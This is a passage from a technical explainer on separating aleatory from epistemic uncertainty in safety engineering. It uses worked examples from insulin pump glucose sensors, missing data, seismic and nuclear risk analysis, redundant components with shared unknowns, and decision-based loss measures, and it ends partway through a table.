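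One blood test can reduce the uncertainty about the sensor's bias. Suppose the test has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5, or a variance of 25. The difference between the sensor's average and the test result measures the bias with an error variance of 4 + 25 = 29, where 4 is the variance of the noise left in the average. Combining this measurement with the designer's initial variance of 64, using the same rule as the filter's correction step, reduces the variance of the bias to 64 × 29/(64 + 29), or about 20. The pump can then subtract the estimated bias from later readings.

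| Source of the glucose estimate | Variance from noise | Variance from bias | Typical error (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 100 | 64 | 12.8 |
| Average of 25 readings | 4 | 64 | 8.2 |
| One reading from a sensor with half the noise | 25 | 64 | 9.4 |
| Average of 25 later readings, corrected using one blood test | 4 | 20 | 4.9 |

Taking more readings reduces the estimate's error from noise, but each new reading is as noisy as before. A less noisy sensor reduces the aleatory uncertainty of each reading. An independent reference reduces uncertainty about the bias, which is epistemic and, in Young's terms, mechanism-reducible. A designer who classifies all of this as aleatory sensor noise will miss the cheapest improvement in the table.

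The filter's variance does not reflect the sensor's bias, because its model contains no bias. With drifting glucose and this biased sensor, the filter would still report a typical error of 6.2, but the actual typical error would be √(39 + 64), or about 10.1. Designers can add the bias to the filter as another unknown, but the filter then needs reference measurements to estimate it. *Estimating Plasma Glucose from Interstitial Glucose*, a review of calibration methods, describes a filter that combines frequent sensor readings with occasional fingerstick tests. This filter outperformed calibration from a single test.

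A reading can also change the kind of uncertainty without changing the amount. In an example from Young, a hidden bit and the bit to be predicted are independent fair coin tosses. Knowing the hidden bit would not help with the prediction, so all the uncertainty is aleatory. Then a sensor reports whether the two bits differ. The odds are still fifty-fifty, but anyone who learned the hidden bit could now work out the other one, so the uncertainty has become epistemic. Glucose readings have a similar effect. Before the first reading, knowing the sensor's bias would reveal nothing about the wearer's glucose, but afterward it would help in estimating the glucose from the reading.

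Real sensor errors fall between pure noise and constant bias. *Bayesian denoising algorithm dealing with colored, non-stationary noise* describes glucose sensor noise whose statistical properties change over time, for instance as an electrode degrades. In "coloured" noise, each error tends to resemble the ones near it, so averaging removes less of the noise. Constant bias is the extreme case, in which every error is the same. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, averaging 25 readings leaves a noise variance of about 11, instead of the 4 that independent errors would give.

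A bias can also change after calibration. In a recording shown by Sparacino and colleagues, a filter recalibrated a sensor using two blood samples, and the typical difference from blood glucose fell from 41 to 32 mg/dL. They also report a study in which the timing of calibration samples mattered even more than their number, and calibration worked best when glucose was stable. Timing matters because these sensors measure glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind blood glucose. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the lag is ten minutes, a sensor that measures the fluid perfectly reads 20 mg/dL above blood glucose, and calibrating at that moment would build the difference into later readings.

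Undetected sensor bias can be dangerous. According to *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings below the wearer's actual glucose. Over an extended period, such readings can lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. By January 7, 2026, Abbott, the manufacturer, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. Further readings from the same faulty sensor would not have exposed the error. The FDA tells patients to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor's readings do not match their symptoms.

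A second sensor helps only if its errors differ from the first sensor's. In the example, averaging the readings of two sensors with independent biases reduces the bias variance from 64 to 32, but two sensors from the same faulty batch could share one bias and leave the variance at 64. Pinto describes voting schemes that compare two or three sensors, and notes that engineers guard against shared failures in computers by using different processors, programming languages and compilers. He also points out that a sensor that stops and one that reads wrongly need different methods of detection. A biased sensor is harder to notice than a stopped one because it keeps sending plausible numbers.

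### Four meanings of "missing data"

Engineers use "missing data" for at least four problems, which differ in what is uncertain and in what would help.

| What is missing | Example from the pump | Resulting uncertainty | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reading during operation | The sensor sends nothing for half an hour | Epistemic, about present glucose | The next reading or a blood test |
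| A variable nobody measures | The pump has no information about exercise | Aleatory, given the present inputs | A new input, such as a step counter |
| A region of the training data | The records contain no hard exercise | Epistemic and mechanism-reducible | Records from supervised exercise |
| A label | A record of a meal and a dose lacks the glucose value half an hour later | Epistemic and usually sample-reducible | Labels for more of the recorded cases |

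Missing labels are most familiar from image recognition, where a car can collect millions of pictures but people have to label them. In the pump's training data, the label is a later reading from the same sensor, so a gap in the readings during operation can become a missing label when developers train on the recording. If the sensor tends to fail during hard exercise, enough gaps will leave the training data with no labeled examples of those conditions. The cause may be an adhesive strip that sweat loosens, in which case more records from the same design would lack the same examples.

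### Why the data are missing

The cause of a gap determines whether the remaining data are still representative. Statisticians use a classification by Donald Rubin with three categories:

- Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of the values, recorded or not. Radio interference at arbitrary moments is an example.
- They are missing at random if the chance depends only on information in the record, such as the time of day.
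- They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself, even after one allows for everything in the record.

Data that are "missing at random" can still be missing in an obvious pattern. *Missing Data Statistics Provide Causal Insights into Data Loss* (Braem, Yavuz and colleagues, 2024) describes one such pattern in two-week glucose recordings from people with type 2 diabetes. Their sensors could store at most eight hours of data between synchronisations with a receiver. In the 73 usable recordings, data were missing more often between 22:00 and 01:00 than at most other hours, which the researchers attribute to the limited storage and the participants' sleep. Someone who synchronises the sensor at 22:00 and again at 07:00 waits nine hours, one more than the sensor can store. An analyst who knows the time of each gap can allow for this pattern.

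Braem and colleagues also examined the lengths of the gaps. If readings are lost independently at random, the number of gaps falls exponentially with their length. The 97 gaps in the glucose data fitted this pattern, but thousands of gaps in a wristband's heart rate and step counts did not, so they classified the wristband data as missing not at random. This inference is weak, because an unusual distribution of gap lengths can have causes that do not depend on the missing values. They themselves attributed the heavy loss of step counts on days six and seven to the wristband's storage being full. No test on the recorded values alone can settle whether the missing ones were different. That requires knowledge of how the device fails, or measurements from another source.

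Data missing not at random can make a patient look safer than they are. *GLU*, a paper on software for analysing glucose recordings, gives the example of a sensor that comes off during swimming, when the swimmer's glucose is low. Suppose a swimmer's glucose is 65 for one hour in the pool and 120 for the rest of the day. Losing the hour in the pool barely changes the average, which is recorded as 120 instead of 117.7. But it hides all the time the swimmer spent below 70, which was 4.2 percent of the day. *Consequences of Data Loss on Clinical Decision-Making in Continuous Glucose Monitoring* gives the usual target for time below range as under 4 percent, so the swimmer appears to meet the target despite missing it.

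The same problem can affect tests of the sensors themselves. *Toward standardized continuous glucose monitoring validation*, a comment on an accuracy study of one sensor, objects that the study did not report which of the three kinds of missingness applied. If a sensor tends to drop out when its readings would have been inaccurate, analyzing only the remaining readings makes it look more accurate than it is.

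During operation, a gap of this kind is evidence about the missing values. Suppose a wearer's glucose is low 5 percent of the time, and the sensor drops out in 20 percent of low periods but in only 2 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 are low and 10 of those have a dropout, while 19 of the other 950 do. The chance that glucose is low during a dropout is therefore 10/29, or 34 percent, compared with 5 percent overall. The Kalman filter in the earlier example does not use this evidence. It keeps its estimate where it was and widens the error equally in both directions, which is right only if the gap is unrelated to the missing values.

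### Filling gaps with the average

Many learned components need a number for every input, so developers fill the gaps, most simply with the average of the recorded values. If a wearer's glucose readings have a variance of 900, replacing a random quarter of them with the average lowers the variance to 675. Glucose then appears steadier than it is, and a model trained on the filled record may learn too small a spread.

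The damage during operation can be worse. Suppose the pump's last estimate before a half-hour gap was 80 mg/dL and the wearer's long-term average is 140. Filling the gap with the average gives the prediction component what looks like an ordinary safe reading. The Kalman filter would keep the estimate at 80 with an error of 13.7, which implies a 23 percent chance that glucose is already below 70. The filled value hides the gap, the recent low estimate and the growing uncertainty. The designer cannot rely on the learned component's own uncertainty estimate to reveal the problem, because that estimate can fall when inputs are missing.

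A better way to fill gaps is to use estimates that have their own variances. *Stacked LSTM based deep recurrent neural network with kalman smoothing*, a paper on a learned glucose predictor, prepares the sensor data with a relative of the Kalman filter. This produces a continuous series of estimates, and the variance of each indicates how reliable the data were at that time. Developers can pass this variance to the rest of the system, or at least add an input that marks which values were measured. Other methods calculate prediction intervals when some sensors are missing. None of these measures corrects for gaps that depend on the missing values unless developers model that dependence.

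### More sensors or more examples

If different kinds of missing data need different remedies, estimating aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separately might help in deciding which data to collect. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea for classification. Its hypothesis was that adding types of data, such as a laboratory test alongside a medical record, reduces aleatory uncertainty, while adding training examples reduces epistemic uncertainty.

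The procedure starts with the cheapest type of data. For each new case, the model produces a set of possible labels by conformal prediction, which makes the sets large enough to contain the right label at a chosen average rate. If the set contains a single label, the procedure accepts it. If the set is larger, the procedure rejects the prediction and compares the estimated epistemic and aleatory uncertainties. If the epistemic uncertainty is at least as large as the aleatory, it calls for labels on more training examples like this case. Otherwise it calls for the next, more expensive type of data about the case itself. It stops when one label remains or when there are no more types of data to add.

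Part of the hypothesis has a mathematical basis. With the true probabilities, an extra input never raises the average entropy of the label, and it lowers that entropy by exactly the new information it carries about the label. This holds only on average, so a particular test result can still raise the entropy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90 of those 100 and for 90 healthy patients. For the 180 patients who test positive, the uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, because half of them are ill. For the other 820, it falls enough to bring the average down to 0.26 bits.

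The argument for the epistemic part rests on a stronger assumption, that more examples keep narrowing the range of plausible probabilities. Hoarau and colleagues show that, under this assumption, epistemic uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The assumption fails in Young's two-region example, because examples from the wrong region don't narrow the range, however many the developer collects.

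The experiments used a small set of wine measurements, photographs of insects with locations and DNA sequences, and hospital records with laboratory tests and microbiological cultures. Hoarau and colleagues tried eight methods of separating the two kinds of uncertainty. These are the rejections for one of them, an ensemble of five neural networks, after training on the largest data sets:

| Data used | Mainly epistemic rejections | Mainly aleatory rejections |
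|---|---|---|
| Insects: photograph | 1,143 | 2,576 |
| Insects: photograph and location | 328 | 3,345 |
| Insects: DNA only | 0 | 0 |
| Patients: basic record | 4 | 13,270 |
| Patients: record and laboratory tests | 164 | 6,089 |
| Patients: record, laboratory tests and cultures | 423 | 4,132 |

The hospital results fit the aleatory half of the hypothesis. In 18,000 test cases, aleatory rejections fell by more than two thirds as the model received more types of data, and they fell at each step for all eight methods. With the ensemble, epistemic rejections rose but stayed few. Extra inputs can raise epistemic uncertainty, as the step counter did for the pump.

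The extra tests helped with some diseases far more than others. The ensemble detected 0 percent of *E. coli* infections with the basic record, 2 percent with laboratory tests and 40 percent with cultures. For high blood pressure, cultures brought no improvement over laboratory tests. A new type of data reduces aleatory uncertainty only if it is informative about the question.

The insect results are less clear. Adding the location to the photograph reduced the ensemble's epistemic rejections and increased its aleatory ones, the opposite of what the hypothesis suggests. Across the eight methods, aleatory rejections rose for four and fell for four, yet Hoarau and colleagues write that these rejections decrease as types of data are added. The counts do not refute the hypothesis either, because they show only which part of the uncertainty was larger in each rejected case. If a case's epistemic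 part falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and its aleatory part from 0.6 to 0.5, the case moves from the epistemic count to the aleatory count even though both parts have shrunk. The DNA model performed far better, but it used DNA instead of the photograph and location, so it does not test the effect of adding a type of data.

More training examples reduced epistemic rejections, as expected. But the added examples were chosen at random, so these runs did not test the rule of seeking examples similar to the rejected case. The procedure also treats the aleatory and epistemic estimates as directly comparable, which Hoarau and colleagues call a reasonable default.

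Accepted predictions were more accurate than the rest. With photographs and locations, the ensemble was right for 59 percent of all the insects. It accepted 327 cases out of 4,000 and was right for 89.9 percent of them. The 89.9 percent is below the 95 percent the researchers set for conformal prediction because the guarantee applies to the label sets on average over all cases, not to the accepted cases alone. In the hospital data, the models were too weak for a 95 percent requirement, so the researchers lowered it to 50 percent.

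They also filled gaps in the hospital records with the average. A missing test result can be informative. If doctors order a culture only when they suspect an infection, for instance, a missing culture suggests that they didn't suspect one, and filling in the average removes that information. Some of the estimated aleatory uncertainty may therefore have come from how the researchers prepared the data.

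Hoarau and colleagues compared eight ways of separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty with one another. They did not compare them with a procedure that chooses what to buy without separating the two, which is the most important comparison for a designer with a budget.

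## When the distinction changes a decision

Separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty takes data, computing time and expert judgement, which a designer could use elsewhere if the separation wouldn't change the decision. Earthquake engineers argued about this in the 1990s, after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee published guidance on estimating how often strong shaking will hit a site. The guidance told analysts to keep the two kinds of uncertainty strictly apart. A US National Research Council panel reviewed it in 1997, and the panel's chapter *Treatment of Uncertainty* makes a strong case that the distinction often makes no difference.

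### A bet on a hidden coin

Uncertainty about how a fair coin lands is aleatory before the toss and epistemic afterwards, while a hand still covers the result. The probability of heads is one half in both cases. The panel noted that a rational person should therefore accept the same bets before and after the toss.

The panel also argues that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of model. An analyst can treat earthquakes in a region as random events, or can describe individual faults whose positions, lengths and stresses are unknown. Those unknowns give the fault model far more epistemic uncertainty, but the total uncertainty about future earthquakes is about the same in both models. So is the mean hazard, which is the chance of damaging shaking averaged over everything the analyst does not know.

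In an invented example, one model gives a site a 1 percent chance of damaging shaking each year. Another includes a nearby fault that is active with probability 0.1. The yearly chance is 9.1 percent if the fault is active and 0.1 percent if it is not, so the mean is still 0.1 × 9.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1 percent, but the median falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. A builder who designs for the median would put up a much weaker structure after switching models, although nobody has learned anything about the ground. The panel objected to such rules because they make a decision depend on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

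*Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes some theorists' view that all uncertainty is epistemic and that a random model only expresses what the analyst understands about a process. Someone who does not know a coin's bias, for example, can average the usual coin-toss formula over the possible biases and bet using the resulting probability. But the lecture also reports that analysts generally accept the distinction and that it has proved useful in decisions about nuclear safety. The 1997 panel also saw a use for the distinction while experts are comparing hypotheses and data, but thought the mean hazard was usually enough for the final decision.

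### When the estimate may change after the decision

The panel made an exception for estimates that new knowledge may revise after the decision-maker has committed to a design. A plant may meet a regulatory limit today, but if a later study raises the mean hazard above the limit, the owner has to strengthen a finished structure, which is expensive. If the study lowers the mean hazard, the owner gains little because the structure is already built. The possible loss outweighs the possible gain, so the owner should consider how much the estimate might change.

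Suppose a maker of delivery robots estimates that they will have 8 collisions per million kilometres, and the law allows 10. A second sensor costs $20 per robot if fitted in the factory and $60 if added later. If 8 is a well-established rate, the estimate won't change, and the robots meet the limit without the sensor. If 8 is the average of two equally likely rates, 3 and 13, a year of operation will show which is right. There is a 50% chance that the maker will then have to add the sensor, so the expected cost of waiting is $30 per robot. Fitting the sensor in the factory is therefore cheaper in this second case, even though the estimate is the same.

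The decision depends on how much of the total uncertainty new information might resolve during the life of the project, not on the amount of epistemic uncertainty today. If nobody will ever discover whether the robots' true rate is 3 or 13, the estimate will stay at 8 and the maker will never be legally required to add the sensor.

Forecasting how an estimate will change is difficult, and the panel did not recommend it, even for critical facilities. It suggested showing decision-makers each expert's mean hazard estimate instead. If the experts disagree widely, the shared estimate may well change later. The panel admitted that this is an imperfect substitute, because new evidence might show that all of the current experts are wrong.

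### Five conditions

In the coin argument, a person bets once on a single coin, cannot look under the hand and cannot be made to pay for changing the bet later. Engineering decisions often differ from this in ways that make the distinction matter:

- The designer can learn something before acting.
- Revising the decision later is costly.
- Several components share the same ignorance.
- The system meets the same unknown again and again.
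- The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses.

The distinction matters even for a bet on a coin toss if the bettor can learn more before guessing. Suppose a correct guess wins $10 and a wrong one loses $10. Without a look at the coin, the bet is worth nothing on average, whether the guess comes before or after the toss. After the toss, a look at the covered coin is worth up to $10 because it guarantees a win, but before the toss there is no result to see.

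In an example from *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, a structure's strength varies around an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the load varies around 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The structure fails if the load exceeds the strength, which has a probability of 0.27 percent. If the engineers do not know the average strength, and it could equally well be 45 or 55, the failure probability is either 1.0 percent or 0.06 percent, with a mean of 0.54 percent. That mean narrowly exceeds a limit of 0.5 percent. Strengthening the structure would solve the problem, but a cheap set of material tests would have a 50 percent chance of showing that no strengthening is necessary. The paper recommends using sensitivity analysis to find which unknown parameters affect the failure probability most, then collecting data on those.

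Classifying uncertainty as aleatory or epistemic is only a rough guide to how much of it can be reduced before a decision is due. The random drift in glucose over the next five minutes is aleatory, yet an insulin pump can remove much of that uncertainty if it can postpone its decision until the next reading. Conversely, some uncertainty is epistemic but would take a two-year laboratory study to reduce, which is too late to help with tonight's dose.

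The last condition, different responses, often applies to two uncertainties about the same device. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector with an unknown rate of false alarms. Experiments can establish the rate, but the timing of the next false alarm stays random, so the operators still need a procedure for checking alarms. Testing is needed to determine whether a running system does better when it responds to each kind of uncertainty separately.

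### Three units that share one unknown

Engineers often install several units so that one can take over when another fails. Suppose a system has three, each of which fails with probability 0.01 when needed. If the engineers know this figure and the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose the figure is uncertain. With probability 0.9 the units are good and each fails with probability 0.001. With probability 0.1 they share a weakness and each fails with probability 0.091. The average for one unit is still 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01. But the probability that all three fail is

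0.9 × 0.001³ + 0.1 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.000075

which is about 75 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the case in which the units share the weakness.

| Event | Per million uses, if the figure of 0.01 is known | Per million uses, with the shared unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A particular unit fails | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| At least one of the three fails | 29,701 | 27,588 |
| At least two fail | 298 | 2,336 |
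| All three fail | 1 | 75 |

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events statistically dependent, and that an analyst who models it as separate chance in each unit may overlook the dependence. The units need not affect one another physically. One unit's failure is evidence that they all share the weakness, which raises the probability that a second unit will fail from 1 percent to 8.3 percent.

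Nuclear safety analysts call this a state-of-knowledge correlation. Guidance from the NRC explains it with two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if neither opens. If analysts estimate both failure probabilities from the same records, any error in the estimate applies to both valves. Writing X for the uncertain failure probability, the average probability of a double failure is

E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X)

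where E is the average and Var the variance. With the numbers above, E(X)² is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.000729, so the average is 0.000829. An analyst who multiplies the two averages keeps only the 0.0001. The error grows with the number of units and with the uncertainty about X.

A computer simulation can easily account for the correlation. In each run, the program draws one failure probability and applies it to every unit whose estimate came from the same data, instead of drawing a new one for each unit. The NRC also warns that analysts who save time by discarding combinations of failures that seem too rare to matter can, if they ignore the correlation, discard one that belongs in the analysis.

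The correlation differs from common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a flood, disables several units. A flood can be aleatory and still make failures dependent, so the NRC requires analysts to model both the correlation and common-cause failure. It also expects the correlation to weaken as engineers collect separate data on different groups of components.

This calculation is consistent with the 1997 panel, because relabelling leaves the average unchanged as long as the analyst preserves the dependence between units. If the three units came from separate factories, each with an independent 10 percent chance of the weakness, all three would again fail together once in a million uses, even though the uncertainty about the factories would still be epistemic. The label is useful here because it prompts the analyst to ask what the units have in common.

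The distinction affects whether the designer should add a fourth unit or test the existing ones. If each unit's failure probability is known to be 0.01, a fourth unit makes total failure 100 times rarer. If the units share an unknown failure probability, assumed to be either 0.001 or 0.091, a fourth unit makes total failure only 11 times rarer, and testing is far more effective. If one unit then works 100 times in a row, the higher value becomes very unlikely, and the estimated probability of triple failure drops from 75 in a million to about 8 in a billion. The same tests would not change the estimate if the probability were already known to be 0.01.

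Dependence between failures can help a system that needs every component to work, because failures that coincide disrupt it on fewer occasions. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5 percent of the time. The correlation in its data raises the probability that both steps fail from 0.25 to 1.67 percent, which would harm a pair of backup units. It also lowers the probability that at least one step fails from 9.75 to 8.33 percent, which would help a chain in which any failure is fatal.

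### Redundant learned components

Three copies of one neural network make the same mistake when given the same image. Designers can train three different networks instead, but if all three learn from the same images, their training has the same gaps. If those images include no overturned lorries, for example, all three networks may fail to recognise one, and a vote among them will not correct the error.

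Software engineers have long studied a similar problem in N-version programming, where teams independently write versions of the same program in the hope that they will contain different bugs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) replaced the teams with AI agents and ran 48 versions on a million inputs. Twenty-seven versions never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Many of the failing versions failed on overlapping sets of inputs, and using different agents, AI models or programming languages did not by itself prevent this. This is only indirect evidence about perception, because the agents wrote conventional programs.

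*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring the protection redundancy provides as the share of the improvement expected from independent failures that a majority vote achieves. In the three-unit example, a single unit fails 10,000 times in a million uses. A majority vote would cut this to 298 if failures were independent, but it cuts it only to 2,336. The vote therefore achieves 7,664 of the expected reduction of 9,702, or 79 percent, but the system still fails nearly eight times as often as an engineer who assumed independence would expect. For safety, the designer should consider the number of remaining failures as well as the percentage.

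Perception systems add another difficulty because one image contains many objects. Two detectors may each find most of the road users in a scene but both miss the same cyclist. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) therefore extends two existing reliability measures to individual objects.

Even networks with different training data can fail together if they depend on the same input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that when AI agents vote on a decision, using a variety of models does not prevent a common failure if every agent receives the same faulty evidence. A car with three networks that share one dirty camera has the same weakness. A second camera could help with the dirty lens, but it would not make up for a lack of images of overturned lorries in the training data.

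To calculate the combined risk, a designer needs to know how often components fail together, but such data are scarce. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) suggests a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects that splits the problem into parts. Engineers could estimate from weather records how often a road is foggy, and from separate trials how often a camera and a lidar miss an obstacle in fog. Suppose a road is foggy 5 percent of the time, and each sensor misses 20 percent of obstacles in fog and 0.1 percent in clear air. If fog is the only link between the sensors' misses, both miss an obstacle about 0.2 percent of the time. Multiplying their overall miss rates, about 1.1 percent each, would give only 0.012 percent.

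### The same unknown again and again

Successive uses of one component can share an unknown, just as different components can, so Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen extend their warning to reliability over time. A self-driving shuttle might pass the same junction 50 times a week, with a 1 percent chance of misreading the signal each time. That 1 percent could be a known rate with independent errors. It could also be the average of two possible rates, 0.1 percent with probability 0.9 and 9.1 percent with probability 0.1, perhaps because nobody knows whether the training data covered this type of signal. The expected number of misreadings is 0.5 per week in both cases.

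| In one week | Known rate | Unknown rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one misreading | 39% | 14% |
| Three or more misreadings | 1.4% | 8.5% |

Which case is worse depends on how many misreadings the shuttle and its operators can handle. If a single misreading could cause a crash, the known rate is worse, and the shuttle needs protection on every pass, such as a lower speed. If remote operators can deal with two misreadings a week but not three, the unknown rate is worse, because errors come in clusters that exceed the operators' capacity.

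The distinction also affects recovery. When the rate is known, the shuttle can return to normal driving after a misreading, since the chance of another is still 1 percent. When the rate is unknown, a misreading on the first pass raises the probability of the higher rate from 10 to 91 percent, and the chance of a misreading on the next pass to 8.3 percent. The shuttle should then stay in its fallback until someone has investigated, because returning to normal driving would expose passengers to the same fault again.

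Adaptation is possible only if experience can change the estimate. After 50 passes without an error, the probability of the higher rate falls to about 0.1 percent, and the operator has a reason to relax the precautions at that junction. If the rate is known to be a constant 1 percent, a week without errors is luck, and the operator would have to change the system to make the next week safer, for instance by adding a radio link to the traffic signal.

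### Relabelling the uncertainties of a reactor weld

If labels are partly a matter of judgement, a safety analysis may reach different conclusions depending on who assigns them. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) tested this at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*. They modelled a weld in a nuclear reactor's cooling system, where cracks can start and slowly grow through the metal. Their model calculated the pressure at which the weld would rupture after 60 years.

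The model's inputs included the stress that welding leaves in the metal, the strength of the metal and the parameters that govern how cracks start and grow. Unwin and colleagues gave each input a probability distribution. In seven cases, they changed only whether they labelled the inputs aleatory or epistemic. They labelled all the main inputs aleatory in one case, all epistemic in another, and used a mix in the other five. In an eighth case, they treated two inputs as aleatory but made the distributions themselves uncertain.

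The calculation used two nested loops. The outer loop drew values for the epistemic inputs. For each outer draw, the inner loop drew sets of values for the aleatory inputs and calculated a rupture pressure for each set. With 3,000 draws in each loop, every case produced nine million rupture pressures.

When Unwin and colleagues pooled all the pressures, the eight cases gave nearly identical distributions. About 17 percent of the pressures were zero, which in this simplified model means that a crack had gone through the wall. They acknowledge that the agreement could seem trivial, because pooling ignores the aleatory and epistemic labels.

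The results differed between cases once the calculation used the labels. Unwin and colleagues averaged the pressures within each outer draw, which gave 3,000 averages per case, and took as a cautious figure the value that 95 percent of those averages exceed. This figure varied by more than 30 megapascals between cases, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5. Whether the stress left by welding was labeled aleatory or epistemic had a particularly large effect. They also tried low percentiles instead of averages. The many zeros made some of these hard to compare, and none was clearly unaffected by the labels.

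The cautious figure depends on which uncertainty is epistemic, even when the possible welds are the same. Suppose a weld ruptures at 60 megapascals, plus or minus 20 because of stress and plus or minus 5 because of the metal's strength. If only stress is epistemic, averaging over strength leaves two possible averages, 40 and 80, and a cautious analyst reports 40. If only strength is epistemic, averaging over stress leaves 55 and 65, and the analyst reports 55.

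Unwin and colleagues concluded that decisions based on separate results for aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are unlikely to hold up if the uncertainties are relabelled, and that analysts who keep the distinction need a consistent and defensible basis for it. This supports the 1997 panel's complaint about medians and percentiles. An engineer who adopts a rule such as "the average must be acceptable with 95 percent confidence" has to decide in advance which uncertainties are aleatory and which are epistemic, or somebody can meet the requirement by changing the labels.

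The study is weaker evidence for the claim that the distinction never helps. It compared summary figures that a decision-maker might use, rather than decisions and their consequences. It also covered only one weld at one age, with no chance to inspect it first or revise the design later, so it lacked most of the conditions under which the distinction matters. For example, two welds made by the same process could share the same unknown stress. An analyst who pooled the results for each weld into one probability of rupture, then multiplied the two probabilities, would repeat the mistake in the three-unit example.

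### Measuring uncertainty by the loss at stake

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision instead of the labels. The designer lists the possible actions and assigns a loss to each combination of action and outcome. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss given current beliefs, and that lowest expected loss is the measure of uncertainty. In symbols,

uncertainty = minimum over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

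where a is the action, z the unknown outcome and ℓ the loss. Familiar measures are special cases. If the action is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty equals the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, the uncertainty equals the entropy.

The insulin pump has a predicted 16 percent risk of low glucose. Suppose normal dosing causes a loss of 100 if glucose goes low and none otherwise, while the fallback always causes a loss of 10 because it controls glucose less well. Normal dosing has an expected loss of 16, so the fallback is better and the uncertainty in this sense is 10. If the risk were 50 percent, the entropy would rise from 0.63 bits to 1 bit, but this uncertainty would still be 10 because the pump would use the fallback anyway.

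The same calculation shows whether more information is worth having. Bickford Smith and colleagues ask how much the expected loss would fall, on average, after new data arrive. Here are three ways in which the 16 percent could arise, assuming that a test could reveal which type of wearer the pump is treating:

| Risk for the two equally common types of wearer | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
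|---|---|---|---|
| 16% and 16% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2% and 30% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 14% and 18% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With risks of 2 and 30 percent, the test allows normal dosing for half the wearers, which cuts the average loss to (2 + 10)/2 = 6. With risks of 14 and 18 percent, the test would still remove the epistemic part of the uncertainty, but it wouldn't change the decision, because the fallback is better for both types. A designer who collected data wherever there was epistemic uncertainty would waste money in the second case.

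Decision theorists have used this idea, called "expected value of sample information", since at least the 1960s. It also covers the other conditions, because the loss includes the cost of a later retrofit and the beliefs about what will fail include a weakness shared by several units. Its result for the hidden coin is consistent with the 1997 panel's view. The best bet has the same expected loss before and after the toss, and only the value of looking changes.

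Bickford Smith and colleagues can still divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, by asking how much of it unlimited new data would remove. The division depends on how one would collect the data, as in Young's two-region example. Since nobody has unlimited data, they advise focusing on how much uncertainty one can expect to remove with the amount of data one could actually collect.

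For a single decision with known losses, this approach makes the two labels unnecessary in principle. The labels are harder to replace when a component serves decisions that its makers cannot foresee. The supplier of a pedestrian detector may not know how a carmaker weighs a needless stop against a missed pedestrian, and so cannot calculate one expected loss for every customer. The supplier can still report how much the predictions vary by chance, how much they might change with more data, and which data would change them.

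The approach also needs numbers that may be hard to obtain. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that people often struggle to specify their losses, and estimating the value of future data requires a model of what those data will look like. If the pump's model puts the risk of low glucose at 2 percent when it is really 30 percent, the calculation will favour normal dosing and assign little value to a test that might have exposed the error. The researchers therefore insist on checking predictions against outside evidence, because a model's own uncertainty doesn't reliably show whether to trust it.

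## How to estimate the two parts in a learned component

The value of more data depends on how much it might change the estimated risk, so a designer needs to estimate how much of a prediction's uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. An ordinary trained network does not provide this estimate, because it gives only one prediction for each input, and many other networks could have fitted the same training data about as well and predicted something different. Most estimation methods therefore compare the predictions of several plausible models, or approximate that comparison with less computation.

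### Splitting a variance

For a number such as glucose, the comparison uses the law of total variance:

Var(y) = E[σ²(w)] + Var[μ(w)]

Here y is the glucose level in half an hour, given the pump's present inputs, and w denotes the model's parameters. A model with parameters w predicts a mean μ(w) and a noise variance σ²(w). E is the average over the candidate values of w, weighted by their plausibility given the training data. The first term is the average noise variance, which is the aleatory part. The second term, Var[μ(w)], is the variance of the predicted means over the same weighted candidates. It measures how much the candidates' predictions differ, which is the epistemic part.

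Suppose the developers have trained five models on the same records and treat them as equally plausible. Here are their predictions in two invented cases, in mg/dL:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 80, 140, 100, 160, 120 | 110, 112, 108, 111, 109 |
| Noise (standard deviation) predicted by each model | 15 | 32 |
| Aleatory variance | 225 | 1,024 |
| Epistemic variance | 800 | 2 |
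| Total variance | 1,025 | 1,026 |

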